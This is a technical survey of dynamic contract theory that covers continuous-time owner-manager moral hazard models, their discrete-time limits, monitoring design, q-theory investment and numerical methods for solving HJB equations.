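Possamaï and Rossato add accidents of varying size, up to some maximum, to Sannikov's model. The manager can make them rarer, but can't prevent them entirely or make them smaller. The owner can lower W by a different amount for each size of accident.

When accidents can happen, a pension is no longer equivalent to a single final payment. A retired manager takes no care, and while the owner pays his pension, she bears the project's accidents, which cost her m a year on average. A single payment ends the contract and her exposure to these losses.

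Suppose that u = √c, the discount rates are equal and payoffs are scaled as in Sannikov's model. A lifelong pension worth W to the manager then costs the principal W² + m. A lump sum worth the same to him costs only W², so she always prefers the lump sum. Possamaï and Rossato show that the golden parachute takes this form for equal discount rates in general.

If the manager is more impatient than the owner, the pension has the advantage that she can pay him early. Take r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, again with square-root utility. Replacing the final payment with one more instant of pension changes her profit at a rate proportional to

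$$\frac{(r-\rho)^2}{\rho}W^2-\rho m ,$$

which is positive when W is above √m. She therefore pays a manager with a higher W a shrinking pension until W has fallen to √m, and then ends the contract with a lump sum. Below √m she pays the lump sum at once. Possamaï and Rossato find that if accidents are small enough, ending the contract is never optimal. That case requires the first dollar to have finite marginal utility, so it can't arise with u = √c.

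When the owner is moderately more impatient than the manager, both kinds of golden parachute are again possible, and the lump sum is paid at low W. When she is far more impatient, no optimal contract exists, because she can still exploit promises of payment in the distant future, as she could without accidents.

Except in that last case, these results show how the owner would end the manager's work, but not whether she ever would. Without accidents, Possamaï and Touzi could compare retirement with one more instant of work using the derivatives at a single W. With accidents, the comparison also involves F at every value to which an accident could take W. Possamaï and Rossato prove that the owner's best profit is the only viscosity solution of the resulting equation, but they leave open whether the best contract has a golden parachute. In one of their computations, accidents costing only 2.5%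 of the project's average value halve the owner's profit.

### Limited liability with a deadline

*A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* again assumes Brownian noise and a risk-averse manager, with W measured in money. The owner pays nothing before the deadline, so there is no payout threshold.

Her expected profit is the output so far, minus W, plus the value φ(t, W) of the effort still to come. Write α for the manager's risk aversion and κ = (1 + ασ²)/2. Effort equals sensitivity here, and after compensating the manager for work and risk, the owner gains Y − κY² a year. The HJB equation is

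$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial t}+\max_Y\Big\{Y-\kappa Y^2+\kappa Y^2\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial W}+\tfrac12\sigma^2Y^2\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial W^2}\Big\}=0 ,$$

with φ equal to zero at the deadline and at W = 0. The expression in braces is Y minus a multiple of Y², so its maximum is half the best Y. Therefore

$$Y=-2\,\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial t}.$$

The manager's effort is twice the rate at which φ, the value of his remaining work, falls over time. If ασ² = 1 and W is so high that it has a negligible chance of reaching zero, φ is a quarter of the remaining time and effort is 0.5, as in Holmström and Milgrom's linear contract.

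By the main theorem, φ is the only bounded solution of this equation and has derivatives of every order before the deadline while W is positive. Standard results don't apply because the owner could choose Y close to zero, which would almost eliminate the noise in W. The proof therefore uses a clock that runs at speed Y². On that clock, W is a Brownian motion with fixed drift and volatility, and the owner controls only how much time passes on it before the deadline.

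A further theorem shows that with positive probability W reaches zero before the deadline and the manager stops working early.

*Sequential optimal contracting in continuous time* had already combined a deadline with limited liability, and it also allows several payment dates. But it caps Y and proves only that the owner's profit is continuous between payment dates and is a viscosity solution. The smoothness of φ is a stronger result, because the derivative of φ gives the manager's effort at every W and every date.

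## What continuous observation adds, and whether it approximates short periods

Real owners read monthly or daily accounts. Sannikov's contract is a good guide for them only if it is close to the best contract for short periods. That depends on how the noise is distributed within each period.

### What one day's accounts reveal

Over a short period of length Δ, the noise in output, σ√Δ, is much larger than the contribution of effort, aΔ. For the small firm, a daily output one standard deviation below zero is only about 3% less likely if the manager works at 0.5 than if he idles. A year of daily accounts contains at least as much information as one annual figure, but each day adds very little of it.

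This makes it very inefficient to react harshly to single results. Suppose the owner pays a fixed wage and dismisses the manager with nothing if one period's cash flow falls below some limit. The job is worth 0.5 to him, r is 0.1, and he can idle or work at effort 0.5, which lowers his utility by 0.325 a year. If he chooses his effort and she checks the cash flow once a year, a manager who works hard is dismissed with a probability of about 4% a year under the lowest limit that makes him work. If they do so every day, the probability is about 47% a year. He is much less likely to fall below the limit in a single daily check than in a yearly one, but he is checked 250 times a year.

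Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions*, proved a general result of this kind for two-player games. When players act often, Brownian news can provide incentives only through transfers, which help one player at the other's expense, and not through "value burning", meaning punishments that lower the players' combined payoff. News that arrives in jumps can provide incentives through either.

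Small movements in the promise W avoid the problem. If W moves by an amount of order √Δ each period, and effort shifts the odds of a good result by order √Δ, the manager's expected reward for effort is of order Δ, the same order as his cost of effort. The variance of W's movement each period is also of order Δ, so the owner's loss from exposing him to risk is proportional to the period's length. Pay for one period is only of order Δ, so tying it to that period's output adds almost nothing to his incentives.

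### Two models that converge

In *Dynamic Security Design*, Biais and colleagues started from a firm whose cash flow in each period takes one of two values,

$$\mu\Delta+\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt\Delta ,$$

where ε has mean zero and variance one. As before, the manager can hide cash and keep a fraction λ of it. With μ = 10, σ = 5 and even odds, the firm earns 2.28 or loses 0.61 each month. If λ = 1, the manager must gain 2.89 by reporting a good month, so a bad month lowers his promise by about 1.44. When W is below 1.44, he has too little to lose, and the owner has to close the firm with some probability or shrink it. With daily accounts, the corresponding figure is 0.32.

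As Δ goes to zero, this region of random closure shrinks to the point W = 0, and the region in which the manager gets paid shrinks to the threshold W̄. Biais and colleagues proved that the owner's profit function converges uniformly and that the path of W converges in distribution. The limit is DeMarzo and Sannikov's contract. The two values of ε needn't be equally likely, so the firm could make a small gain in most periods and a large loss in a few.

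Holmström and Milgrom's linear contract is harder to obtain as a limit of discrete-time contracts. *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision* (Hellwig and Schmidt, 2001) shows that the best contracts in a model with finitely many possible profits per period converge to the continuous-time one. But these discrete-time contracts are linear in the number of times each profit level occurs, not necessarily in total profit.

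Suppose profit in each period is −1, 1/e or 1, multiplied by √Δ. Since e is irrational, the owner can work out from the total how often each level occurred. If the middle level is a sign of slacking, she can penalise it, however short the periods are. In the continuous-time model, an owner who sees only total profit can't do this.

Hellwig and Schmidt restored the link by assuming that the owner sees only the final total and that the manager can secretly destroy profit. A manager with ten middle results has a total profit of 3.68√Δ. He could destroy 1.68√Δ of it to match the total of a manager with six good results and four bad ones, so the owner can't pay him less than that manager. Under these assumptions, a contract linear in total profit is nearly optimal when periods are short.

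Assuming a finite number of outcomes also avoids a problem that Müller found in 2000. If noise is normal in each period and penalties are unlimited, the owner can get as close as she likes to the first best by punishing only extremely bad results, with harsher penalties for rarer results. The discrete problem then has no solution. Limited liability rules out such penalties in Sannikov's model.

### How the shape of the noise changes the cost

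Sadzik and Stacchetti (2012), in *Agency Models with Frequent Actions*, asked the same question with a risk-averse manager and almost any kind of noise. In their model, the surprise in one period's output is √Δ times a random variable x with density g, mean zero and variance σ². Total output approaches the same Brownian motion with drift whatever the shape of g, by the central limit theorem. But the best contract's value doesn't always approach Sannikov's, because the owner sees each period's output, and the shape of g disappears only when the shocks from many periods are added up.

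Let the promise move by r√Δ v(x) in response to the surprise. Consider first a manager who chooses his effort without seeing x. He works at a > 0 only if

$$h'(a)=-\int v(x)\,g'(x)\,dx=E\Big[v(x)\cdot\frac{-g'(x)}{g(x)}\Big].$$

The ratio −g′/g measures how strongly a result x points to more effort. The owner wants the v with the smallest variance that satisfies this condition, and the best choice is proportional to the ratio itself. Its variance is

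$$\Theta(a)=\frac{h'(a)^2}{V},\qquad V=\int\frac{g'(x)^2}{g(x)}\,dx .$$

Sadzik and Stacchetti call Θ the variance of incentive transfers. V is what statisticians call the Fisher information about the mean. As Δ goes to zero, the owner's profit converges to the solution of

$$F(W)=\max_{a,\,c}\Big\{a-c+F'(W)\big(W-u(c)+h(a)\big)+\tfrac12r\,\Theta(a)F''(W)\Big\},$$

with the same boundary conditions as before. Normal noise has V = 1/σ², which gives Sannikov's equation.

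Double-exponential noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−√2|x|/σ), has the same variance as normal noise but a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails. The ratio −g′/g takes only two values, √2/σ above zero and −√2/σ below it. The best contract therefore raises the promise by a fixed amount after any above-average result and lowers it by the same amount after any below-average one. A little more effort moves many results across the peak, so this rule motivates the manager cheaply. V is 2/σ², and the cost of incentives is half that in the Brownian model.

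We can try each rule on each kind of noise and compare the variance needed to induce the same effort, in units of σ²h′(a)²:

| How the promise responds to output | Normal noise | Double-exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the surprise | 1 | 1 |
| Up or down by a fixed amount | 1.57 | 0.5 |

The linear rule motivates the manager under both kinds of noise, but half of the risk he bears is unnecessary when noise is double-exponential. Sadzik and Stacchetti prove that no single contract is close to optimal for two such kinds of noise, even if V is the same for both. An owner with short accounting periods therefore can't use Sannikov's solution to work out how the promise should respond to each result unless she also knows the shape of the noise.

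In Sannikov's example, where F′ = −1 and F″ = −2, halving Θ raises the best effort from 0.43 to 0.51. It also doubles the discount rate at which hiring stops being worthwhile, from 0.625 to 1.25. (The theorem requires bounded utility, which √c isn't, but a cap far above the retirement point changes none of these numbers.)

Bounded noise can remove the cost altogether. If the density falls linearly to zero at both ends, V is infinite. A manager who slacks then sometimes produces results that could not have occurred if he had worked, often enough that the owner can deter him at almost no cost. Her profit approaches the first best. At W = 0.333 in the example, she would earn 0.073 instead of about 0.006.

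The cost also depends on what the manager sees before he acts. If he already knows x, he needs a reason to work at every value of x. A jump in the promise at zero motivates him only when x is close to zero, so to get constant effort the owner must make the promise rise steadily with output. With double-exponential noise, this raises the cost back to σ²h′(a)². At least when the owner wants constant effort, this contradicts a corollary in Sadzik and Stacchetti's draft, which states that private information never makes incentives more expensive. The corollary is correct for normal noise.

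The same reasoning explains why Biais and colleagues could use such lopsided cash flows. Their manager sees the cash before deciding whether to hide it, so the payoff promised to him has to rise by λ for every dollar at every level of output. The variance of that promised payoff is then λ²σ² per unit of time, whatever the shape of the noise.

The linear rule costs σ²h′(a)² under any noise with variance σ², and it works whatever the manager sees before acting. So in all these models, Sannikov's profit is a lower bound on the limiting profit as periods shorten. I find this reassuring about the direction of the error but not its size, which ranges from zero to the entire cost of hidden effort.

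All of this assumes that each period's accounts become less informative as periods shorten. If a day's output revealed as much about that day's effort as a year's output reveals about that year's effort, the owner would approach the first best by checking more often. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, found a similar dependence on how informative short periods are in a game between a long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones.

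### When the owner chooses what to observe

In the models so far, the owner takes the noise as given. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022), she designs the signal herself. She doesn't see her revenue. She pays a fixed wage, buys information about whether the manager is working, and decides after each signal whether to keep him. More precise signals cost more.

If she must keep him working for as long as she employs him, the best signal is rare bad news, and she dismisses him for good the first time it arrives. Suppose the news arrives at rate q if he works and n times as often if he idles. He works if

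$$q\,(n-1)\,W\ \ge\ rh ,$$

where h is his cost of effort. With the numbers from the daily accounts (W = 0.5, h = 0.325, r = 0.1), the left-hand side without W must be at least 0.065. News that is twice as likely if he idles would have to arrive about once in 15 years. News that is fourteen times as likely would arrive once in 200 years. Either is far better than dismissing him after a bad day, which would happen to nearly half of hard-working managers each year.

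The news is never conclusive, so an innocent manager can lose his job. Wong's main example of a cost function charges n − 1 − log n for each arrival, and the best precision then satisfies

$$\log n+\frac1n-1=F(W)-WF'(W).$$

The right-hand side is the height at which the tangent to F crosses the vertical axis. F is concave, so this height rises with W. While no bad news arrives, W grows, because the manager has to be compensated for the risk of dismissal. The owner therefore buys more precise news, and since the manager also has more to lose, bad news can be much rarer. It becomes rare so quickly that some managers are never dismissed.

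Wong shows that the owner does better to combine weak signals into one strong enough to justify dismissal, and to reveal nothing in the meantime, than to buy many weak signals and change W after each one, as the owner in the Brownian model has to. Each time W changes, the manager learns how much he still has to lose, and he can slack when that is little. Preventing this is costly. When the signals are combined, the contract depends only on how long the manager has worked there. Wong notes that dismissals do become less common with tenure in labour data, though employers learning who suits the job would produce the same pattern.

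If the owner may also employ the manager without asking for effort, she can use good news too. In some versions of the contract, after a trial period with one kind of news, she either dismisses him or gives him tenure, which means he keeps the job but never has to work again. Tenure has the same role here as the golden parachute in Sannikov's model.

Piskorski and Westerfield (2016), in *Optimal Dynamic Contracts with Moral Hazard and Costly Monitoring*, keep performance pay and add monitoring to it. Their monitoring produces conclusive evidence of shirking, and the owner chooses how often it does so. A simple version of the trade-off uses the manager who can idle or work at 0.5. Without monitoring, he needs a sensitivity of Y = 0.65. If idling gets him caught at rate q and costs him W, he works when

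$$0.5\,Y+\frac{qW}{r}\ \ge\ 0.325 .$$

With W = 0.5 and r = 0.1, a detection rate of 3% a year lowers the necessary Y to 0.35, which reduces the variance of W by about 70%. At 6.5% a year, Y can be zero. In Piskorski and Westerfield's model, the owner likewise uses monitoring to make W less volatile and costly termination less likely. Monitoring and performance pay can each rise over some ranges of past performance and fall over others.

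The difference from Wong's contract comes partly from the evidence available. Conclusive evidence can't wrongly implicate an honest manager, so the risk he bears in Piskorski and Westerfield's model comes from output, while in Wong's it comes from false alarms. Limits on monitoring can even reverse the kind of news the owner wants. In *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2024), she divides a fixed monitoring capacity between evidence for and against effort. When W is low, she looks only for evidence that the manager worked, and when it is high, mainly for evidence that he didn't. Wong's owner can instead make bad news more frequent, so she uses bad news even when W is low.

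### Which features depend on Brownian noise

W is still the state variable in all of these models, and the owner still balances its drift against the cost of moving it. In Sadzik and Stacchetti's limit, the rule for pay is also unchanged. If the manager doesn't see the noise before acting, the inverse Euler equation can be derived as before, with Θ in place of σ²γ(a)². The manager still retires with pay where F meets F₀, although that point moves when Θ changes.

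W responds linearly to each surprise because the noise is normal or because the manager sees the noise before he acts. The size of the risk cost depends on the same assumptions, and it affects how much effort the owner induces and whether she hires anyone. The manager slides gradually towards dismissal only when news is weak and continuous, so he gets no such warning if the owner can buy a decisive signal.

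## A second observed state variable: from an ordinary to a partial differential equation

In most of the contracts so far, the firm stayed the same and only the promise W changed. A real firm's stock of machines, number of customers and prices also change, and the same promise may then cost the owner more or less. Suppose both parties observe one of these quantities, K. The owner's best profit becomes F(W, K), and the HJB equation becomes a partial differential equation because it now contains derivatives of F with respect to both W and K.

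### Two sources of news

Take Sannikov's model and let K be the price of output, so that effort a earns Ka. The price follows

$$dK_t=m\,dt+s\,dB'_t ,$$

where m and s may depend on K, B′ is independent of the noise in output, and the manager can't influence the price. The martingale representation theorem now gives W one sensitivity for each source of news:

$$dW=r\big(W-u(c)+h(a)\big)dt+rY(dX-a\,dt)+rZ(dK-m\,dt).$$

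If the manager idles, he lowers the average of dX − a dt but doesn't change the average of dK − m dt, so Z doesn't affect his choice and he still picks the effort that maximises Ya − h(a). The rest of the incentive proof still holds because the owner sees K and so calculates W correctly whatever he has done. If his effort also raised K, he would count its effect on W through both Y and Z, but it would still be enough to check his incentives at each instant.

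Itô's lemma needs a new term when two variables move together. Let W and K both stand at 1 and each move up or down by 0.1. If they always move in the same direction, their product averages 1.01, just as W² did with one variable. If they always move in opposite directions, it becomes 0.99. If they move independently, it stays at 1 on average. The average change in F therefore includes the covariance of the two movements times the cross-derivative F_WK, which is the rate at which the slope of F in W changes with K. (Subscripts denote partial derivatives.) In this model the covariance is rs²Z per unit of time, and the HJB equation is

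$$\begin{aligned}rF=\max_{a,\,c,\,Z}\Big\{&r(Ka-c)+r\big(W-u(c)+h(a)\big)F_W+mF_K\\&+\tfrac12r^2\big(\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2+s^2Z^2\big)F_{WW}+\tfrac12s^2F_{KK}+rs^2Z\,F_{WK}\Big\}.\end{aligned}$$

If F is strictly concave in W, the best response to price news is

$$Z=-\frac{F_{WK}}{r\,F_{WW}} .$$

With this choice, F_W doesn't react to the price news. While pay is positive, F_W equals −1/u′(c), so pay doesn't react either. The owner fully insures the manager's current pay against the price but lets his future prospects move with it. If a higher price lowers her marginal cost of promising him utility, W rises with the price.

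The owner has less freedom when K moves with the noise in output itself. Y then determines both the manager's incentives and the covariance, and the terms that contain it are

$$\tfrac12r^2\sigma^2Y^2F_{WW}+r\sigma sY\,F_{WK}.$$

If F_WK is positive, the principal may want more sensitivity than the minimum that induces effort. Concavity in W ruled this out in Sannikov's model, but it is no longer enough to do so here.

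### Constant returns remove a variable

DeMarzo, Fishman and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Agency and the q Theory of Investment*, let K be the firm's capital. They keep the risk-neutral manager who gains λ from each dollar he diverts or fails to earn, and they again let him discount at r and the owner at a lower rate ρ. Each unit of capital earns μ a year on average, with noise σ. The owner chooses the investment rate i, which costs g(i) per unit of capital, and capital depreciates at rate δ:

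$$dK=(i-\delta)K\,dt .$$

The manager's stake must rise by at least λ for each dollar of output, so the noise in W is λσK. Between payments,

$$\rho F=\max_i\Big\{K\big(\mu-g(i)\big)+(i-\delta)KF_K+rWF_W+\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2K^2F_{WW}\Big\}.$$

The equation has no cross-derivative because K has no noise of its own, but it is still a partial differential equation.

Now double both K and W. The owner can run the larger firm by copying the smaller firm's contract and doubling every dollar amount. Output, investment costs, the manager's gain from shirking and the liquidation value all double, so her profit does too. The same argument works for any factor, and therefore

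$$F(W,K)=K\,p(w),\qquad w=\frac WK .$$

Differentiating gives F_W = p′, F_K = p − wp′ and F_WW = p″/K. When we substitute these, every term contains one factor of K. Dividing by it leaves an ordinary differential equation:

$$\rho p=\max_i\Big\{\mu-g(i)+(i-\delta)(p-wp')+rwp'+\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2p''\Big\}.$$

At w = 0, the firm closes and p equals the firm's liquidation value per unit of capital. The upper boundary is the payout threshold w̄, which satisfies the same two conditions as in DeMarzo and Sannikov's model.

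The best investment rate satisfies g′(i) = p − wp′. The right-hand side is what economists call marginal q, the value of one more unit of capital. Average q is the value of the whole firm, including the manager's stake, divided by its capital, or p + w. Researchers often use average q in place of marginal q because it is much easier to measure, and without the agency problem the two would be equal here. With it, they differ by

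$$w\,\big(1+p'(w)\big).$$

An extra machine spreads the manager's existing stake over more capital. This lowers w and brings the firm closer to closure, so the machine adds less than the average value of the existing machines. The gap disappears at w = 0, where the firm closes, and at w̄, where p′ = −1.

In DeMarzo and colleagues' numerical example, μ is 20%, σ is 26%, δ is 12.5%, λ is 0.2, and the liquidation value is 0.97 per unit of capital. The owner discounts at 4.6% and the manager at 5%. Investing i per unit of capital costs i + i², so i is half the difference between marginal q and one. The rest of the table follows from their solution.

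| Manager's stake w | Average q | Marginal q | Investment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (closure) | 0.97 | 0.97 | −1.5% |
| 0.11 (best start for the owner) | 1.18 | 1.07 | 3.5% |
| 0.43 (payout threshold) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 12.7% |
| No agency problem | 1.31 | 1.31 | 15.5% |

The firm always invests too little, and it invests even less after bad results, although its opportunities haven't changed. Across 5,000 simulated histories of up to 20 years, the agency problem lowers the average investment rate by about 6 percentage points and the firm's value by about 6%.

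The large effect on investment depends on the chosen parameter values, and it would be smaller for a firm that grew more slowly. At the payout threshold, the manager's impatience costs only 0.0017 a year per unit of capital, yet investment is almost 3 percentage points below the first best. Without the agency problem, the firm's growth rate would be only 1.6 points below the owner's discount rate. Most of the firm's value would therefore lie far in the future, and a small permanent cost would change that value a lot.

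DeMarzo and colleagues also let the price of output jump between a low and a high level. When the price changes, the owner moves w to the point where the slope of the new profit curve equals the slope of the old one. This rule is the counterpart of the rule for Z. The manager gains when the price rises and loses when it falls, though he caused neither, and if w is low enough, a fall in price closes the firm at once. A good contract can therefore reward executives for luck. This result could reverse if closing the firm were much less wasteful when the price is high.

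When the price can jump, a firm with a high price and a low w can have the same average q as one with a low price and a high w, but the second has the higher marginal q and invests more. The manager's stake is proportional to the loss the firm could absorb before closing, so DeMarzo and colleagues argue that empirical researchers should measure financial slack (cash and unused credit) instead of cash flow.

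One of the four co-authors had used scaling before. Zhiguo He (2009), in *Optimal Executive Compensation when Firm Size Follows Geometric Brownian Motion*, studied a manager whose effort raises the growth rate of the firm itself. The same noise then moves K and W, and all three second derivatives appear. Under scaling, they combine into a square:

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2K^2\big(F_{KK}+2YF_{WK}+Y^2F_{WW}\big)=\tfrac12\sigma^2K\,(Y-w)^2p''(w).$$

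As w approaches Y, the noise in w vanishes. The manager's stake then rises and falls in proportion to the firm, as a block of shares would, and bad luck can no longer bring w to zero. In He's model, when the manager is as patient as the investors, granting shares for good past performance implements the best contract.

Scaling fails if any part of the model isn't proportional to K. If the manager could leave for a job that pays a fixed sum, the value of that job per unit of the firm's capital would be higher for a small firm than for a large one, and the owner would have to track both variables. Scaling also requires growth to be equally volatile at every size, but large firms tend to grow more steadily than small ones.

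### A problem that stays two-dimensional

Décamps and Villeneuve (2018), in *A two-dimensional control problem arising from dynamic contracting theory*, study a firm whose profitability wanders, so that closing it may eventually be right even without an agency problem. Let K now be the yearly rate of profit, which both parties see. If the manager works,

$$dK=\sigma\,dB .$$

If the manager shirks, K falls on average by A a year, and he enjoys a benefit worth λA a year. Both parties are risk-neutral and discount at rate r. The manager has limited liability, and the firm is worth nothing once closed.

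Without the agency problem, the owner would close the firm when K fell to

$$K^*=-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2r}} .$$

With σ = 1 and r = 0.1, this is about −2.24. She accepts losses of up to 2.24 a year because profits may recover.

To keep the manager working, she must let W respond to K with a sensitivity Y of at least λ. If W reaches zero, she has to close the firm. Write S = F + W for the joint value of the owner's and manager's claims. While the firm operates,

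$$rS=\max_{Y\ge\lambda}\Big\{K+rWS_W+\tfrac12\sigma^2\big(S_{KK}+2YS_{WK}+Y^2S_{WW}\big)\Big\}.$$

This is a free-boundary problem because the boundary where she closes the firm is unknown in advance. The problem also doesn't scale, because adding a constant to K changes the firm's distance from K*.

Suppose Y = λ throughout. Then the noise cancels in W − λK, which only grows, at the rate rW. If W starts on or above the line W = λ(K − K*), it can't reach zero before K reaches K*, so the joint value equals that of a firm without an agency problem. If W starts below the line, it may reach zero before K reaches K*. With λ = 0.5 and K = 1, for example, the line is at W = 1.62. If W is only 1 and profitability suddenly drops by 2, W falls to zero and the owner must close a firm that is worth about 2.9.

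As long as W is below the line, deferring the manager's pay reduces this risk. Once W reaches it, the owner can pay him rW a year, which keeps W on the line until K reaches K*. This pay equals a fraction rλ of profits plus a fixed coupon of −rλK*. In the example, he gets 5% of profits plus about 0.11 a year, much like someone who holds shares and a bond.

Proving that Y = λ is best is the hard part. The verification argument applies Itô's lemma to S, so S needs enough derivatives. Strulovici and Szydlowski's results don't apply because they cover only one state. The usual theorems for several states don't apply either, because they require noise in every direction and here a single noise moves both variables along a line.

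Décamps and Villeneuve turn this into an advantage. They replace K by the shortfall z = λ(K − K*) − W, which has no noise and falls at the rate rW. With S written as a function of z and W, the equation becomes

$$rW\,S_z=rW\,S_W+\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2S_{WW}-rS+K^*+\frac{W+z}{\lambda}.$$

(The paper's printed version omits the discounting term and σ², which doesn't affect the argument.) This equation is parabolic, like the heat equation, with z in the role of time. Heat flow smooths out kinks in the temperature, and by standard results for parabolic equations, S has derivatives of every order wherever K > K* and W > 0.

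Those results stop at W = 0, where z no longer moves. Décamps and Villeneuve first show that near this edge S is at most a multiple of W, and then that its slope there exists and is finite. Earlier papers on similar problems had taken this for granted. The slope matters because of the formula

$$S_W(W,K)=E\big[S_W(0,K_\tau)\,;\ W\text{ reaches zero before }K\text{ reaches }K^*\big],$$

where τ is the time at which W reaches zero. An extra dollar of promise is valuable only in the cases where the firm would otherwise have closed too early. From this formula they prove that

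$$S_{WW}<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{WK}+\lambda S_{WW}<0 .$$

The second inequality concerns the cross-derivative. Together, the two inequalities imply that raising Y above λ always lowers the right-hand side of the HJB equation. The usual verification argument then completes the proof.

The analysis so far covers only contracts under which the manager always works. Décamps and Villeneuve show that the owner can sometimes do better by letting him shirk. Close to K*, a fall in profitability barely reduces the firm's value because the firm is about to close anyway, but the manager still gets the full benefit of shirking. In the example, when W is on or above the line, letting him shirk raises the joint value if K is within about 0.11 of K*. When profitability is constant, some parameter values rule out shirking under the best contract. No parameter values do so in this model, and finding the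 best contract that allows shirking is an open problem.

### Computing F on a grid

The shooting method doesn't extend to two state variables, because F(W, K) has a different unknown slope at W = 0 for every K. In Sannikov's equation, a single slope at W = 0 determined the whole curve.

The standard alternative is to compute F only at the points of a grid and replace its derivatives with differences between neighbouring points. The maximum in the HJB equation still makes the system nonlinear. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, handles this by fixing a guess for pay, effort and sensitivity at every grid point. The equations for F are then linear, so a computer can solve them directly. It then finds the best choices at each point given this F, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes.

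*The value of the information in the Moral Hazard setting* (2023) applies this method to a problem like Sannikov's. The grid must be finite, so the authors cap W, use the retirement profit beyond the cap, and vary the cap to check that it doesn't affect the results. *Contracting with discretionary bonuses* (2025) uses a similar scheme with 100 time steps. A general theorem guarantees that this scheme converges to the viscosity solution as the grid becomes finer.

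The cross-derivative makes such guarantees harder to get. They usually require each value of F to be a weighted average of its neighbours' values, with no negative weights. When W and K move closely together, a poorly chosen grid produces negative weights. In Décamps and Villeneuve's problem, we can avoid this by setting the spacing in W to λ times the spacing in K, so that the noise moves the firm's state exactly along the grid's diagonals.

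The number of values to compute grows exponentially with the number of states. With 200 points per variable, one state requires 200 values, two require 40,000 and three require 8 million. *A General Model for Continuous Time Principal-Agent Problem Under Hidden Action* (2026) leads to an HJB equation with five states besides time. At the same resolution, F would have 320 billion values at each date. For this general model, the paper proves only one of the two viscosity conditions for F and leaves the other as a conjecture.

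### Linear programming and duality

Phelan and Townsend (1991), in *Computing Multi-Period, Information-Constrained Optima*, had solved the discrete-time problem without derivatives. They let the owner choose at random, so the unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of effort, output, pay and next promise. Expected profit is linear in these probabilities, and so are the conditions that the promise is kept, that output has the right distribution for each effort, and that the manager prefers the recommended effort. The owner's problem is therefore a linear program for each current promise. The computer solves it for every promise on the grid, updates F and repeats.

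This method finds the best contract on the grid even if F isn't concave or the manager has only a few possible efforts, but it requires large computations. QuantEcon's *Repeated Moral Hazard*, an online lecture that recomputes Phelan and Townsend's examples, uses 4 efforts, 2 outputs and 81 pay levels in its one-period version. If we add 100 possible promises, each program has 64,800 unknowns, and each round requires 100 programs. A second state with 100 levels would multiply the number of programs by 100.

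*Computing Moral-Hazard Problems Using the Dantzig-Wolfe Decomposition Algorithm* (Prescott, 1998) reduced the computational burden by splitting each program into smaller ones. Another approach, duality, attaches a multiplier to each constraint, finds the best pay given those multipliers, and adjusts them until the constraints hold. Pay can then take any value, so it needs no grid. But this again gives the value of the best contract with lotteries, which may be higher than the owner could earn without them.

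Sannikov presented his differential equation as a much simpler procedure than these discrete-time methods, which is true with one state variable. With two or more, the continuous-time problem also needs a large grid, and its remaining advantage is that the owner has fewer choices to make at each point.

### Neural networks

A neural network can represent F without a grid. In *DeepPAAC*, Ludkovski, Xie and Zhu (2025) train one network for F and at least one more for the owner's choices. At randomly drawn values of time and the states, the program computes the residual, which is the gap between the two sides of the HJB equation. It adjusts the first network to shrink the residual and the others to raise the equation's right-hand side. This is policy iteration with a few small adjustments in place of each exact solution.

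On a test problem with one state and three choices, their method typically took 450 training steps and 16 seconds on a single graphics processor. An older network design took 5,770 steps and 333 seconds, and one of its five runs never met the stopping rule. A problem with two states needed 51,570 steps under a stricter rule, and one with two states and two choices needed more than 85,000. The amount of computation clearly depends on the problem's size, though it doesn't multiply as it does on a grid.

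*Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) reports accurate solutions in far higher dimensions, on control problems built to have known answers. It also proves a convergence result for networks whose width grows without limit, but real networks have finite width. Contracts add a further difficulty because the owner controls W's volatility. Ludkovski and colleagues point out that the standard convergence proofs for policy iteration cover problems in which nobody controls the volatility, and that the known extensions may not apply to their problem.

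### Checking a computed contract

A small residual limits the error in a computed solution only if it is small everywhere. Suppose a smooth function G has the right boundary values, and the right-hand side of the HJB equation never exceeds ρG by more than ε. The verification argument then shows that no contract can earn the owner more than G + ε/ρ. With a discount rate of 10% and a residual of 0.001, this bound is G + 0.01. A computer usually checks the residual at a finite number of points, and the bound can fail if the residual is larger between those points or if the boundary values are wrong.

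Ludkovski and colleagues' two-state test shows how much this can matter, because its exact solution is known from work by Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi. The manager has logarithmic utility, receives one payment at date T, and raises the growth of the firm's value K. The owner's best profit is

$$F(t,W,K)=K-e^{W}+\tfrac14K^2e^{-W}\big(e^{\sigma^2(T-t)}-1\big).$$

The first two terms are what she would earn if he made no further effort and she paid him what she owes, and the last is the value of his future work. Both network designs met the same stopping rule, a squared residual below 0.001 at every test point. Near K = 1 and W = 0, the new design's error was 0.0025 and the older one's was more than 0.06. If σ and T are both 1, the true value there is 0.43, so the older design was off by about 14% despite meeting the rule.

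We can also use simulation to bound the owner's best possible profit from below. We draw random noise, apply the computed rules for pay and effort, update W and K, and average her profit over many runs. If the contract delivers the promised value and Y is large enough at every moment, she can earn this average, apart from sampling error, so the best possible profit lies between it and the upper bound from the residual.

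If the computation assumed that the manager always works, we also need to check at each grid point whether letting him shirk would raise the right-hand side of the HJB equation. It never does under DeMarzo and colleagues' condition that the manager's gain from shirking is small enough. Décamps and Villeneuve's contract fails this test near K*, even though its formula is exact.

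## Hidden state variables, learning and private savings

The W in the owner's records is wrong if the manager has secretly neglected something that affects future output, such as customer goodwill. It can also be wrong if the owner is still learning about the firm or if the manager has secret savings. In each case, the usual remedy is to track a second number, the marginal value to the manager of whatever is hidden.

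### A stock that effort builds

Let K be the stock of goodwill. Effort adds to it, it decays at rate κ, and output depends on the stock instead of on today's effort:

$$dX_t=K_t\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t,\qquad dK_t=(a_t-\kappa K_t)\,dt .$$

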